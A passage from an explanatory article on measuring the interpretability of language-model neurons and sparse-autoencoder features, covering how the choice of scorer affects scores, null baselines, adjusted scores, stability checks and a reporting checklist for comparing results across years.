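| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The score function for intruder detection no longer contains E, so changing the explainer, its prompt or its sampled passages can't move the score. Changing the scorer still can. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a group that replaced it with Claude would see scores jump even though the features hadn't changed. This also suggests that a group choosing a scorer to freeze should avoid models of that size. Features generally scored as more interpretable with people than with language models, so a better scorer could still raise the average.

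The main advantage for a yearly series may be that people and models can do exactly the same task. Paulo and Belrose needed only 10 to 20 human answers per feature, or roughly 560 to 1,120 in total. A group could keep those features as anchors and measure each new scorer against the same human answers. This is less reliable if the human scores are noisy. In a smaller comparison with 3 to 5 prompts per feature, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

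The marks may also help a scorer for reasons unrelated to the feature. The intruder's marks fall on arbitrary words, and a scorer might notice this without working out what the other four passages share. The number of marks in the intruder is always the average for the activating passages, rounded down, and a similar regularity revealed answers in fuzzing. Intruder detection therefore needs a baseline score from a rule that uses only the marks, as fuzzing does.

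Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the language model with a 22-million-parameter embedding model, which checks whether a passage lies closer to the activating passages than to the silent ones. A model this small is easy to archive for decades. But its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human scores, partly because it doesn't take the marks' meaning into account.

### Baselines beside the score

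Reporting null baselines is cheaper than linking. If S₀ is the baseline, one can express a score as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect 1:

adjusted score = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Rescaling the scores so that the random-description baseline (0.51) becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1 changes the median for Gemma's neurons from 0.62 to 0.22 and the median for its SAE features from 0.76 to 0.51. This makes the difference between neurons and features clearer, and it makes results from tests with different chance levels easier to read together.

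The adjustment gives misleading values when the baseline is close to 1. On Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, the language models scored 0.838 and the middle-token rule scored 0.979, which gives an adjusted score of about −7. Printing both numbers is more useful. Chen sets two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. The scorer must beat the best of a preselected set of rules that ignore the description, and it must score no higher than that rule when given a shuffled description. Jev's simulation scores on natural windows meet both conditions against rules that use only token positions.

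For fuzzing, matching the marks in silent passages to those in activating ones would hold this baseline at 0.5, but Chen hasn't built such a test set yet. Even a constant baseline wouldn't replace linking, because a more skilful scorer would still inflate the scores.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Before comparing scores between papers, a group should know how much its own score moves when it repeats the measurement. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for this. The group picks one setting, by default the random draw of passages, and runs the evaluation several times with everything else fixed. It then computes two numbers:

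- the intraclass correlation, which should be at least 0.5
- the lift for the top-scoring features, which should be at least 2

They regard passing as necessary, but not as proof that the score measures interpretability. Most of their own results miss the first threshold, and no metric reaches it on either model when the draw or the corpus changes.

Both measures concern individual features, so a group that tracks a yearly average should also report the mean score of each draw. If these means differ by 0.05, a rise of 0.03 the next year is too small to interpret.

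Van der Ben and colleagues also list what every paper should report:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating passages and how the pipeline chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | Intraclass correlation, lift or both |

The sampling field alone would show changes to a test that keeps the same metric name, such as the move from EleutherAI's first detection test to the larger, balanced one in the later paper by members of the same group.

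The most important missing information for comparisons across years is about the scorer. Chen's results suggest recording its version, prompt and answer scale, and whether the text began with the special start marker. Researchers should also record how many units never received a score. Van der Ben and colleagues lost 51% of the Apertus features by requiring exactly ten activating passages per feature, so a later group with a looser rule would be averaging over a different set.
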